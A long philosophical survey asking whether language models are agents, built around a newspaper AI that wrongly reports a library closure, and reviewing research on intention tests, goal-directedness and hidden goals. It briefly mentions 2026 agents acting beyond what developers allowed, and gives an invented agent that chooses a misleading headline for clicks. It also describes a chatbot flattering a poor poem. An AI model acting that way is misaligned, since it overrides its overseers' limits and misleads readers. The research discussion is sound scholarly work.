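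The second premise is hard to apply to a present language model because it is unclear what the model's fixed objective would be. A thermostat's objective is the temperature somebody set on the dial, such as 20 degrees. A language model has several candidates, and none fits well. Predicting the next token was the objective of pre-training, but when the colleague at the newspaper asks for a summary, nothing compares the model's predictions with a correct text. The score learned from human ratings was also used during training, and a model adjusted to score well needn't have a high score as its objective. The company's standing instructions and the colleague's request do direct the model while it runs, but they are pieces of text that can change with every use.

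The model's learned numbers do stay fixed between updates, but they are dispositions rather than an objective. A person's character also hardly changes in an afternoon, yet she can pursue many different ends in that time.

Formosa and colleagues also draw too sharp a contrast between a learning organism and a static machine. Science and Culture reports Suri's example of a chatbot that is told "Jane's sister Mary has a new baby named Allen" and can then name Allen's aunt. The chatbot has adapted to new information, but only for that conversation, after which no record of the sentence remains. Newer systems save past conversations and retrieve them later, and Suri finds it unclear whether they then answer by reasoning or by looking the answer up.

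Philosophers who call a generative model only a tool could perhaps restate their premise to say that the model did not choose whatever objectives it has, and cannot examine and revise what training has made of it. Formosa and colleagues come close to this when they compare current systems to people formed by a strongly oppressive upbringing. Others imposed such a system's "values" through data and feedback, and the system cannot question them.

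The comparison is helpful, but it weakens their conclusion about basic agency. A woman who grew up under oppression and absorbed the belief that she should never contradict her husband still acts when she keeps silent. Philosophers dispute whether she acts autonomously. In procedural theories such as Frankfurt's, that depends on whether she endorses her desires on reflection. Substantive theories also require conditions such as freedom from oppression, because her reflection may only repeat what she learned under it. If a model resembles her, it falls short of autonomous agency, but whether it has basic agency is still open.

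Formosa and colleagues' case against moral agency in present systems rests on how engineers have built them so far, and it does not rule out moral agency for all machines. They contrast a toaster whose designers gave it a light to warn of hot metal with an imaginary one that turns on the light because it has deliberated about a duty to warn people. Even the imaginary toaster can do too little to be much of a moral agent. But they suggest that a system without consciousness might have a limited form of moral agency if it weighed competing moral considerations across a wide range of new cases.

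### What each argument implies about the library summary

Keshet would say that "will" misinformed the town only because residents read it as English, and that the model itself asserted nothing and committed itself to nothing. A defender of the argument from borrowed goals would say that the colleague wanted a shorter article and the model served that purpose badly, as a blunt knife does. Someone who thinks an agent must maintain itself would argue that the error was bad for the readers and the newspaper, but that nothing could be good or bad for the model. Formosa and colleagues would say that the model followed its training and the request, and could not reconsider whether brevity was worth a false statement.

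## Why do others say that it is an agent of some kind?

Philosophers who call generative models agents often agree with the sceptics about how the models work but disagree with them about how much agency requires. Some require only effective behaviour that improves through learning, while others credit a system with beliefs and desires if those best explain what it does.

### Agency without understanding

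Like Keshet, the philosopher Luciano Floridi (2023) thinks little of the models' understanding. In *AI as Agency Without Intelligence*, he writes that they work statistically on the form of texts, whereas people work on the meaning. In one of his examples, from early 2023, ChatGPT got a riddle wrong when asked for the name of Laura's mother's only daughter. Current models handle such riddles easily, but Floridi's argument depends only on the claim that a thing can do a job successfully without understanding it.

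Floridi now holds that "artificial agency" would be a more accurate name than "artificial intelligence". He also uses the term "enveloping" for shaping the surroundings to suit the machine. Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction*, which opens a discussion of his later work, explains the term with the example of a dishwasher, which gets plates as clean as hand washing does but by a very different process. That process works because people have built a closed box for it. A newspaper home page with fixed slots for a headline and a two-line summary arguably envelops a language model in the same way.

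A wave that flattens a sandcastle also has an effect, but Floridi argues that a model, unlike a wave, can learn to have a different or better one. In the library case, he could say that the model acted, though badly, without any understanding of what a council is.

In *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, Van Lier (2023) objects that this use of "agent" is too loose. Floridi and J. W. Sanders had earlier counted anything that initiates a change in its environment as an agent, and remarked that in this respect a man called Jan does not differ from an earthquake. Van Lier replies that "agent" then means no more than "cause". She proposes that an agent is something that things can be "up to".

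She takes her alternative from the philosopher Helen Steward. An animal has to eat, but it settles when to eat, which way to go and how fast to chew. Its nature, past and surroundings limit its options but don't determine which one it takes. Van Lier adds Edmund Husserl's phrase "indeterminate determinability". Someone who knows a friend's style can roughly predict what the friend will do, but the friend can still depart from that style.

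The earthquake comparison is a little unfair, since Floridi and Sanders also require interaction, independence and adaptability, the criteria that Formosa and colleagues use. But van Lier's worry still stands, because it isn't obvious that anything is up to a system just because it can learn. She describes laboratories in which an AI system forms hypotheses, has a robot test them and uses the results to plan further experiments. One could call such a laboratory autonomous or highly automated, since people fixed much of its procedure in advance. *From AI to Octopi and Back* gives the counterexample of an octopus's tentacle, which meets Floridi and Sanders's criteria but isn't an agent, because its behaviour doesn't make sense on its own.

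Van Lier doesn't decide whether language models pass her test. She asks, among other things, whether a model can choose not to answer and whether it can settle anything without a prompt. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, conclude that the models of that time were not agents. In their account, an agent's history, the range of things it can do and its environment must all influence its actions and goals, and its actions must in turn change those influences. They suggest that combining a language model with a suitable architecture and tools for carrying out experiments might produce such an agent. Current AI agents with memory and tools roughly resemble this design, although it is less clear that their stored history shapes their goals as well as their next steps.

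### Agency by degrees

Agency can also be described without a line dividing agents from non-agents. *Understanding Artificial Agency* (Dung, 2025) describes a system by its position on five dimensions, so a system can be more of an agent in some respects and less in others.

| Dimension | What a little of it takes | What a lot of it takes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goal-directedness | Ascribing a goal helps people predict the system | The system calculates which action should bring about the most valuable outcome |
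| Autonomy | The system can start acting by itself | It also relies more on learning than on built-in knowledge |
| Efficacy | It acts on a physical or virtual environment under supervision | It acts on the physical world without human help |
| Planning | It has learned that some results are worth reaching for the sake of later ones | It makes coherent plans over long periods |
| Acting for reasons | It has beliefs that it can combine and revise | It can also reflect on its reasons, and endorse or reject them |

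(Dung's own name for acting for reasons is "intentionality", which here doesn't mean aboutness. He thinks that beliefs alone are not enough for it.)

The model that summarised the library article scores poorly on autonomy and efficacy. It did nothing until the colleague prompted it, and its output reached the town only because she posted it. Dung makes the same two points about ChatGPT, but limits the one about efficacy to models without additional tools. If the newspaper connected the same model to its publishing software and set it to check for new articles every hour, its efficacy score would rise, and arguably its autonomy score too, even though the network itself would be unchanged.

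A total score would hide such differences. Someone with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only by moving their eyes, has very little efficacy in Dung's sense but scores highly on everything else.

Chai and Railton describe agency as a capacity to act on the world and on or with other agents, and their seven capacities overlap with Dung's dimensions. They explain that engineers want more agency in machines because a passenger in a driverless taxi, for example, could never specify every turn and every touch of the brakes, so the car has to find its own means to the destination. Someone who asks an AI agent for a cinema ticket may likewise leave it to look up the showings, read the reviews, recall what the person liked before and pay. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023) calls this "underspecification", the degree to which a system can reach a goal without anyone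 telling it how.

Chai and Railton also argue that acting is a way of learning, because an action always tests an expectation, and a system that acts more freely gets more chances to find out that it was wrong. Their example is AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Its developers argued that it played better as they removed human input, because it no longer shared human players' assumptions.

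A profile isn't enough to decide when to hand over responsibility. An editor who learns that a system scores moderately on planning and low on acting for reasons still doesn't know whether to let it publish unsupervised. In a related objection, Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil argue that having some agent-like qualities differs in kind from being an agent, and that people have to know which they are dealing with. We rely on machines but trust agents, so if a system only resembles an agent, we should keep checking its output and have safeguards in place.

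Symons and Abumusab (2024), in *Social Agency for Artifacts*, see the demand for one sharp criterion of agency as an obstacle. Philosophers who model agency on healthy adults will deny that a chatbot is an agent, and may then overlook how it affects friendships, meetings or courtship. One of the paper's examples is a Google system that can attend a video meeting for a user and deliver her talking points. Such a system could change what a meeting is even if it isn't much like a person.

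Van Lier's examples suggest that even a sharp line between agents and non-agents wouldn't determine who is responsible. A cat that scratches the couch and a twelve-year-old who writes on the wall are both agents, but only the child can be responsible, because we expect a child to understand why it is wrong. Maturity also comes gradually, but the law still sets an age for signing contracts. A scale of agency can help people decide where to draw such a line, but the decision depends on what they need the line for.

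### Learning from reward

Dung relies on work by the philosopher Patrick Butlin, who argues that some systems get more from their training than a useful way for others to describe them. In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself so as to collect more reward over time. The quantity that it learns to increase is typically

G = r(1) + γ·r(2) + γ²·r(3) + …

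where r(1) is the reward after the first step, r(2) the reward after the second, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose developers train the newspaper's AI agent with a reward of 1 for an accurate summary and −2 for a false one. If it posts immediately, its summary is accurate 70% of the time, so its expected reward is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−2) = 0.1. If it first compares its draft with the article, that step brings no reward, but the summary is then accurate 98% of the time. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the expected reward is 0 + 0.9 × (0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × (−2)), or about 0.85. A system that learns well will come to check its drafts, even though checking brings no direct reward.

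Butlin calls this a sensitivity to instrumental value, and he requires that the system learn it. A thermostat also does one thing that leads to another, but an engineer wired in the connection. This partly answers the argument from borrowed goals. The developers chose the reward, but the system itself learned which steps lead to it and now acts on what it learned.

Butlin's bolder claim is that a system acts for reasons if it represents what is likely to follow from each action and how valuable that would be, and chooses on that basis. He argues that such a system acts on facts that count in favour of its actions, given its goals. A simpler learner might store only the two totals, 0.1 and 0.85, with no record of why checking scores higher. If errors stopped mattering and speed became urgent, the simpler learner would need many new trials, while the system with a model of the consequences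 could recalculate.

Dung accepts Butlin's description but not the conclusion. A person's brain also computes the likely results of muscle movements, but she can't reflect on those computations or consciously experience them, so they hardly seem to be her reasons. Dung thinks Butlin is describing a high level of goal-directedness instead. Cats don't reflect on their reasons either, so that may be all Butlin needs for most questions about minimal agency.

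Butlin's argument covers only some of a language model's training. In pre-training, the model's predictions have no effect on the text that comes next, so it has no consequences to learn about. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) likewise treats a model of human text as not goal-directed, and says that developers typically add goal-directedness through instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback. Instruction tuning usually means training the model to imitate examples of good answers. This may well make the model behave more purposefully, but Butlin's argument doesn't cover imitation.

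Training on human ratings does use reward. The score normally applies to the whole answer, so the model can learn to choose an early word because of the sentence it leads to. This is a limited form of instrumental learning, because nothing outside the model responds until the answer is finished. The argument fits best when developers reward an AI agent for completing a task over many steps, and the agent receives search results or error messages as it works.

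Common methods of training with rewards make the rewarded behaviour more likely, but they don't require the network to represent the consequences of its actions. The claim that it acts for reasons therefore depends on whether it has developed such a representation anyway. A model also doesn't usually receive rewards once people are using it, so "it wants reward" could be a poor description of its goal.

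### Belief and desire as the best explanation

Interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs and desires if ascribing them to it explains and predicts its behaviour better than the alternatives do, so they don't need to know how a model learned anything. This view goes beyond the cautious reading of Dennett's stance that Keshet and Freire share.

Others call a chatbot an agent because treating it as one helps them predict what it will do. Someone who asks a chatbot to shorten a report of a vote can predict that it will drop the quotations before the date, cut more if she asks for half the length, and write in Welsh if she says the readers are Welsh. She can predict all of this by assuming that the model is trying to give her what she asked for, and nobody could predict it by studying the network's numbers. The same assumption also covers the many different ways the model can reach the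 same result, a variety that a thermostat lacks.

Goldstein and Levinstein examine whether ChatGPT has beliefs, desires and intentions by asking separately whether it has internal representations and whether it has dispositions to act. Their arguments about representation don't settle the question about action, because something can represent the world without being disposed to act, as a street map does.

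*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) first defends the view that models are like printing presses, which transmit content but don't create it, and shows how even a new sentence could inherit its meaning from human texts. New names are harder for this view to explain. Suppose a user asks a model to name a stray cat, and the model answers "Inkwell" and keeps using the name. No earlier text used "Inkwell" for that cat. An interpretationist can say that the model intended to name the cat. A defender of the printing-press view can answer that the name refers to the cat only because the user asked for a name and accepted this one.

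The trouble with interpretation is that several conflicting stories can fit the same behaviour. At least three would explain the false summary:

- The model believed that the council had decided.
- It knew that the matter was open but wanted a punchier line.
- It had no view about the council and wanted only to produce a likely home-page sentence.

Further questions would help. If the model correctly says when asked that the vote is in March, the false-belief explanation looks weaker. If it writes "may" when given three hundred words, the punchiness explanation looks better, but so does the one about likely sentences, because long articles usually contain more qualifications. Dung himself says that the best way to predict a sufficiently complex foundation model, the kind that pre-training produces, is to attribute to it the goal of accurate text prediction. Someone chatting with a finished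 product would rarely find that the most helpful description.

Chai and Railton point out that people's behaviour also fits more than one account of their preferences, yet people still manage to understand one another. They add that humans are guided in their guesses by having similar bodies and developing in similar ways, which AI agents don't share with us. An interpretationist can reply that if two accounts still fit equally well after every possible test, there is no further fact that either misses.

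Random sampling creates a different problem. If the same request sometimes produces "may" and sometimes "will", no single belief about the council fits every draft. A person who switched between the two within ten minutes would seem not to have made up her mind. So interpretationism may support ascribing some states to the system, such as a stable aim of answering the request, without supporting a belief behind every sentence.

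Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, thinks that all such ascriptions locate agency in the wrong place. On his view, to assert something is to occupy a position in a practice where others can challenge you, demand reasons and withdraw their trust. Only people occupy such positions at present, so any standing a model's sentence has comes from readers and editors. He says that no behavioural evidence could change this, because the question isn't about abilities, but he leaves open whether future institutions could give artificial systems such a position. His argument is persuasive about assertion and responsibility but, like Keshet's, doesn't settle whether a model can act.

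### Better and worse examples

A thing may also be both a tool and an agent. The linguist George Lakoff argued that people sort many things by their likeness to good examples, not by necessary and sufficient conditions. A sparrow, for instance, is a better example of a bird than a penguin is. If "tool" and "agent" work this way, the categories can overlap. A hammer is a very good example of a tool, and an adult human is a very good example of an agent. A guide dog is a fairly good example of an agent, but it also does the work of equipment.

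A model would then be a good example of a tool when it corrects the colleague's commas, and a better example of an agent when it runs the home page overnight. People could also switch between descriptions of a single event. A user might say that a chatbot praised her bad poem because it wanted to please her, while an engineer might say that it did so because raters had preferred flattering answers. The first explanation can help in deciding what to ask next, and the second in deciding how to retrain the model.

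This fits the way people talk, but it doesn't show which resemblances matter. What we owe a guide dog, for example, depends on its ability to suffer, however closely its work resembles a white stick's.

### Which thing would be the agent?

So far "the model" has stood for several different things, and the verdict on the library summary changes with the choice between them.

The first candidate for the agent is the trained network, meaning the learned numbers and the design that uses them. It ranked "may" above "will", so if ranking a word first counts as preferring it, the network preferred the accurate word. The false word came from the random draw, which is separate software. Other people may also have been using the same network that morning for a wedding speech and a tax form, so it is hard to credit it with an aim specific to the library.

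The running system includes the network, the prompt, the temperature setting and the software that draws the tokens. This system did write "will" when the article in its input said "may", so we can at least call that a mistake. The system's boundaries are still uncertain. If each conversation counts as a separate system, and two colleagues get different words from the same request, then only one of the two systems made the mistake. Where an AI agent posts its own summaries, the running system also includes the publishing software, so it has both written and published a falsehood.

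Another candidate for the agent is the character a chatbot plays. Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist, has suggested that we think of a chatbot as playing a role. The network can continue text in many voices, and later training and standing instructions make one of them the default, usually a helpful assistant. The beliefs and wishes would then belong to the character, as Hamlet's belong to Hamlet and not to the actor. On this view, the character in the library case, a brisk news writer, asserted that the council will close the library, and the network did not. If instructed to write as a cautious sub-editor, the same network might have produced a character who wrote "may" instead of "will".

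But a theatre audience knows it is watching a performance, and the residents didn't know they were reading one on the home page. If an actor stays in character while giving a lost tourist false directions, he has misled her, and we blame the actor, who has a life and opinions off the stage. It is unclear what would correspond to the actor here, since Chai and Railton say chatbots have no unified self and only simulate traits such as supportiveness.

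Companies are the clearest candidates. Chai and Railton note that an organised group of agents can itself be capable of agency. A company makes plans, keeps to them and gives reasons for them, so it passes Bratman's test more easily than any chatbot does. The company that sells the service never intended the word "will" to appear in this summary, but it deliberately released a product that turns some uncertain statements into definite ones, at a rate it could have measured. On this reading the model is part of the company's equipment, or perhaps something like the octopus's tentacle. Carrigan (2023), in *The unintelligent agency of generative AI*, similarly argues against Floridi that the agency is spread through the whole system and not located in ChatGPT.

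Van Lier borrows the idea of collaborative agency from the philosopher Sven Nyholm. She argues that a user and a language model produce a meaningful text together, with the user in charge, because someone has to write a suitable prompt and judge the result. She also uses this against Floridi, since a pair that includes a thinking person doesn't lack intelligence. Her description fits a colleague who compares the draft with the article better than one who posts it unread. In the library case, the user and the model together misinformed the town, and the user, who could have noticed the error, didn't check the draft. If the newspaper lets an AI agent post summaries by itself, there is no longer a user to check them.

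## Do current systems pursue goals that nobody gave them?

An AI agent that runs a newspaper's home page may search the archive without being told to, but the search still serves the newspaper's goal. It would be more surprising if the agent also pursued a goal that neither the newspaper nor the developers had chosen. Researchers have looked for signs of such goals, and in 2026 several AI agents did things their developers had not allowed.

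### How a model becomes an AI agent

The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent as a language model plus a "harness". The harness is an ordinary computer program that controls when and how the model is called.

Suppose an editor types one instruction. The harness puts it into a prompt with a list of the available tools and any saved notes, then calls the model. The model produces some text about what to do next, followed by a line in an agreed format that requests an archive search. The harness runs the search, adds the results to the prompt and calls the model again. This cycle of planning, acting and observing continues until the model produces a line marking the task as finished or the harness reaches its step limit.

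The agent's memory is only text that the harness saves and adds to later prompts, so an error in it can spread further than an error in a single summary. If the agent's notes contain the false claim that the council will close the library, every later call that includes those notes starts from that claim, and the headline, the newsletter and the next day's follow-up may all repeat it.

Van Duijn and colleagues define agents as things that act, observe the effects and use the feedback to adapt how they act. A simple thermostat probably wouldn't meet this definition, because it never changes its rule for switching on and off.

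### Should AI systems only advise?

Some people have proposed avoiding the problem by never building agents. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that developers build AI as a tool that only advises, much as a map program proposes a route and leaves the driving to the user. The writer Gwern Branwen replied that competition pushes developers to let their tools act, because a system is slower if a person has to approve each step, and a system that can choose its own actions can choose the ones it learns most from.

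The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues have revived the idea of AI as an adviser. Their paper *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain observations and answer questions without pursuing goals in the world.

One difficulty with this plan is that someone could take a system that only answers questions, repeatedly ask it what to do next, and have a short program carry out the answers, as a harness does. The adviser's builders can't entirely prevent this, but their choice of training would still matter, because a model that was never rewarded for completing tasks may have learned fewer habits of persisting until a task is done.

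### Would it have acted differently?

Finding out whether a system has a goal is easier with a test that doesn't rely on the system's description of itself. In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) start from the idea that a person who acts intends an outcome if they would not have acted had the action made no difference to that outcome.

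Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, refined this into a definition for AI systems. An agent intends an outcome if a different action would become just as good for the agent once that action was guaranteed to have the same outcome. In one example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Bob intends to get the money, because he would leave the garage alone if the insurer were going to pay him anyway. He doesn't intend to destroy the car, because he would still start the fire even if something else were going to destroy the car.

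In an invented example, the home-page agent must choose between a flat headline, "Council will close library", and a cautious one, "Council may close library". It scores headlines only by clicks, at one point per hundred, and predicts 1,000 clicks for the flat headline and 600 for the cautious one. The flat headline also gives readers a false belief.

| | Value of flat headline | Value of cautious headline |
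| --- | --- | --- |
| As things stand | 10 | 6 |
| 1,000 clicks guaranteed either way | 10 | 10 |
| Readers' false belief guaranteed either way | 10 | 6 |

If the clicks were guaranteed either way, the cautious headline would be just as good for the agent, so the agent intended to get the clicks. If the readers' false belief were guaranteed either way, the agent would still prefer the flat headline, so it misled them without intending to. The law sometimes also counts a nearly certain side effect as intended, which is called indirect intent, but Ward and colleagues leave that out.

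The general condition is

U(a) ≤ U(a′, with O fixed as it would be under a)

where a is the chosen action, a′ is an alternative, O is a set of outcomes and U is the value that the agent expects. O must also be minimal, meaning that no smaller set would do. This allows for agents with more than one reason. Suppose the flat headline also fits a narrow column, which is worth another 2 points, so that it scores 12 against 6. Guaranteeing the clicks alone raises the cautious headline to 10, and guaranteeing the fit alone raises it to 8. Only guaranteeing both raises it to 12, so the agent intended both. Adding the readers' false belief to the set would change nothing, so it stays out.

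Ward and colleagues also corrected a fault in Halpern's definition of intending a particular outcome. They imagine an app that recommends videos and gains from the time people spend watching. Some users fall asleep with the app running, which is the best possible result for the app, although no recommendation can cause this. Under Halpern's definition, the app intends people to "watch" only when they fall asleep. The corrected definition limits an agent's intentions to outcomes it believes its choice can affect.

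The agent's beliefs also matter in another way. Louis plans to kill his uncle, and on the way to the uncle's house he is so nervous that he loses control of his car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he didn't intend to kill him by running over the pedestrian, because he didn't know who the pedestrian was.

#### The test on real systems

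Nobody can look up a machine's beliefs and values, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version of the test. An observer ensures that the outcome will happen whatever the system does, then checks whether the system acts differently. Ward and colleagues prove that the two versions agree for an ideal agent, which always finds the best action after any change in its surroundings and changes its action only when it gains by doing so. Current models are at best rough approximations of such an agent.

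The clearest result comes from the video game CoinRun, in which the aim is to collect a coin. Researchers trained a program on the default levels, where the coin is at the far right, and then put the coin directly in front of it. The program carried on to the end of the level. By the behavioural test, collecting the coin was not a sufficient reason for what it did, even though its developers intended that aim. A program trained on levels with coins in many places did change course when the coin moved, so it passed the test for intending to get the coin.

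The first program comes close to having a goal that nobody gave it, because of an accident in the design of the levels. The experiment doesn't fully establish whether the program was aiming for the end of the level or had just learned to keep moving right. To find out, researchers would also have to change where the level ends.

Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. A user who feared a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin, and the model told the user to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was already coming, the model recommended the aspirin. This is evidence that it had intended to get the user to seek help. In another trial, the model was instructed to make the user say "banana". It gave hints about a yellow fruit, stopped when the user mentioned a banana, and kept going when the user mentioned an apple. When it was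 also told that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it steered the user towards "monkey" first and then "banana".

These are a few conversations with an old model, so they illustrate the method but don't show how often it works. In the banana trials, the goal came directly from the instructions. Nobody in the conversation asked the model to prefer emergency help, but OpenAI had trained it to be helpful and harmless, so this preference hardly counts as a goal that nobody gave it.

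In one trial, GPT-4 translated a French text that explained how to make an explosive, but refused to translate the same text when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that the model had intended to teach the user to make explosives, because it stopped once that outcome was certain. Ward and colleagues offer two other explanations. Perhaps the model didn't connect the text with explosives until the user named one, just as Louis didn't connect the pedestrian with his uncle. Or perhaps the added sentence changed how the model balanced being helpful against avoiding harm. Either way, a sentence that guarantees an outcome can also change other things in the model, and the test works only if those stay the same.

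The behavioural test may also be too easy to pass. A thermostat switches on the heater when the room is cold but leaves it off if a wood stove is already keeping the room warm, so by this test it intends the room to be warm. Ward and colleagues accept that their definition covers a very broad range of systems, and they consider it more appropriate the more closely a system resembles a rational agent. An interpretationist, who thinks a system has goals if they explain its behaviour well, may accept this result, but a philosopher who thinks goals require particular inner states will want evidence of those states.

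### How hard do models try?

Other researchers measure goal-directedness as a quantity. MacDermott and colleagues, building on Dennett, measure how well an assumed goal predicts what a system does. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) instead examine whether a system's behaviour is close to the best possible for many simple reward functions. They tested this approach only in toy environments.

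Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, object that such measures can confuse effort with ability. A weak chess player may be trying as hard as a strong one. They therefore define goal-directedness as the propensity to use one's available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal:

GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀)

R is the system's average result, R₀ is the average result of acting at random, and R* is the expected result if the system made full use of its abilities. In an invented example, the task is to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Random choices give 15 cm on average, full use of the model's abilities would give 18 cm, and the model averages 17 cm. Its score is (17 − 15) / (18 − 15), or about 0.67. A model with weak abilities can still score 1 if it uses them fully.

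The experiments used a simulated world with three, four or five blocks. A model could measure a block as often as it liked, but each measurement contained random error, so a careful model would take several and average them. Everitt and colleagues first tested each skill separately, for example by asking only for the height of one block. They used the results to simulate how well the model could do on a larger task, then compared this with its actual performance. They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, with 30 runs for each task and number of blocks.

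Most of the models did not make full use of their abilities. Every one of them took fewer measurements per block when estimating heights was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for instance, measured each block only once, despite writing that it should probably measure again, and built a poor tower. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. Both scored very highly even on a task in which the software randomly changed a fifth of the actions and sometimes inserted irrelevant passages from Wikipedia.

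The models ranked in roughly the same order from task to task, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly stable about each model. When the researchers told Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it", its results improved but stayed well below what it could have achieved. Telling it that its answer didn't matter made its results worse.

The tests that Everitt and colleagues ran in March and April 2025 don't show that today's agents are half-hearted, because developers have since replaced the models tested. The researchers also couldn't systematically test the reasoning models of the time, which often made up the simulation's responses. Their method will remain useful for longer than their scores.

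These experiments also measure only a model's pursuit of the goal in its prompt. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained the models to keep answers short and finish quickly. A model that stops measuring early may therefore be pursuing another goal that conflicts with building a good tower. The experiments can't show whether a model with a low score has no strong goals or has a goal besides the one it received.

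A higher score is not always better. Everitt and colleagues note that many ethical rules require people to pursue their goals only partially. For example, it is good to make money, but not by fraud.

### The pull of a useless key

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested how a model responds to something that looks like a goal but isn't. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model from OpenAI, move through mazes drawn in text. The model saw the whole maze and chose one step at a time towards a marked square.

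The model's steps became less accurate as the mazes grew larger and gained more walls. But its performance didn't change significantly when the researchers rotated or mirrored a maze, or swapped the start and the finish. This suggests the model hadn't just learned a habit such as drifting to the right, though such a habit could still explain what the CoinRun program did.

In some mazes, the model had to fetch a key to get through a locked door, and it succeeded every time. The researchers then removed the door but left the key, which now had no use. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken steps were towards the key. In mazes with two equally short routes, one of which contained a useless key, it collected the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the finish in 71.4% of runs in these mazes, compared with 75.5% in identical mazes without a key.

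Nobody had asked for the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games, and that the instruction in the prompt didn't always override this association. If so, a system can be drawn towards something for reasons that neither its user nor its developers chose. It is less clear whether this amounts to a goal, since it may be more like a habit, as when a person reaches for a light switch while the power is off. One could run Ward and colleagues' test by telling the model that it already holds the key. If it still walked to the key, it probably wasn't doing so in order to get it.

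#### Looking for the plan inside

Arghal and colleagues also looked inside the network using "probes", small separate programs trained to recover information from a model's internal activity. The best probe identified what was in each square of the maze with roughly 70% accuracy. It typically placed the finish within two squares of its true position, so the model seemed to have an approximate map of the maze.

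The map helps explain some of the errors. On average, about 58% of the steps that were wrong in the real maze would have been right in the maze that the probe recovered. The model may have been heading for the finish using an inaccurate representation of its surroundings. But some of the agreement could be chance, because there were only four possible moves and often more than one was good.

Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves at once. Using activity from just after the model wrote out its reasoning, it got the next move right in 66.5% of cases, against 25% for guessing. Longer plans were much harder to recover. At best, the probe got five moves in a row right in 7.3% of cases, against about 0.1% for guessing. These longer sequences were easier to predict from activity before the model reasoned than after, perhaps because reasoning shifts the model's focus to the immediate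 step.

A probe can find information that the model never uses, so the researchers also altered the internal activity directly. Changing single layers at the positions where the probes had found the information had no effect. Only much broader changes altered the model's moves. Arghal and colleagues therefore leave open whether these maps and plans cause the behaviour. The evidence is weaker than in the Othello experiment, where changing the model's internal board changed its moves.

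### Plans and preferences in language

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, gives stronger evidence of planning. They examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet and found that activity corresponding to candidate rhymes, such as "rabbit", appeared before the model began the second line. When they suppressed that activity, the model ended the line with a different word. So the model can select a later word and then choose earlier words that lead up to it, even though it produces only one token at a time.

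This suggests that next-token prediction doesn't rule out looking ahead. The model in the library story could in principle have "settled" on a punchy ending before it wrote "will". But a plan for a line of verse is far shorter than the plans that interested Bratman, and it serves a request that a user has just made.

A longer-lasting goal would presumably show up as a stable preference. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues repeatedly asked models to choose between pairs of described outcomes. If a model picks A over B, B over C and C over A, no ranking fits its choices. Larger models' choices fitted a single ranking better than smaller models' did, which Mazeika and colleagues interpret as a sign that value systems emerge as models grow.

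Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2025) found less stability in *Randomness, Not Representation*. The cultural preferences that models express varied with small changes in how a question was presented. Both findings could be true, since averaging many answers may reveal a tendency even if each answer depends heavily on the wording. Even perfectly consistent answers would only show what a model picks when asked. To count as a goal, the preference would also have to affect what the model does while working on something else.

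#### Did it mean to write that?

Anscombe thought that a person who acts intentionally can say what she is doing without observing herself. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, came close to testing this in a model. He inserted an unrelated word into a model's answer, as if the model had written it, and then asked the model whether it had meant to say that word. The model typically apologised and called the word an accident. Lindsey then repeated the experiment, this time also adding a pattern that represented the word to the model's internal activity at a point before the inserted word. The model was then more likely to accept the word as its own, and it sometimes made up a reason for having chosen it.

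The model's answer therefore seems to depend partly on its earlier internal states, and not only on whether the word suits the text. This is a little like a person remembering what they were about to say. But the experiment also shows that the check can easily go wrong, because the researcher had inserted the word and the model's output still described it as its own. Fenoglio notes Lindsey's conclusion that this kind of awareness is limited, highly unreliable and dependent on context.

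A reliable version could show that something inside the model distinguishes words it was heading towards from words it wasn't, though that would not amount to commitment in Fenoglio's sense.

### Is there a stable agent to have the goals?

Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, question whether a language model in a loop is stable enough to count as a normal agent. Before we credit something with goals, they argue, we have to be able to tell it apart from its surroundings, follow it from one moment to the next, recognise it in a later session and describe it without contradiction. They list four features of language models that get in the way:

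- Models are stateless. They keep no record of one exchange when the next begins, unless someone supplies it again.
- They are stochastic, so the same request can produce different and even contradictory answers.
- They are sensitive to wording, and a trivial change to a prompt can have large effects.
- Everything reaches them through language or other tokens, so an agent deals with a description of its surroundings and can go wrong when the description is ambiguous or misleading.

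The harness helps with some of this. Saved notes give the agent a kind of continuity, software tools leave a record of what it did, and planning modules make its reasoning more systematic. Perrier and Bennett think these additions hide the weaknesses without removing them. Memory is only more text in the prompt, and the model may contradict it. Two agents can also share one model and part of one memory, which makes it hard to say whether there are really two.

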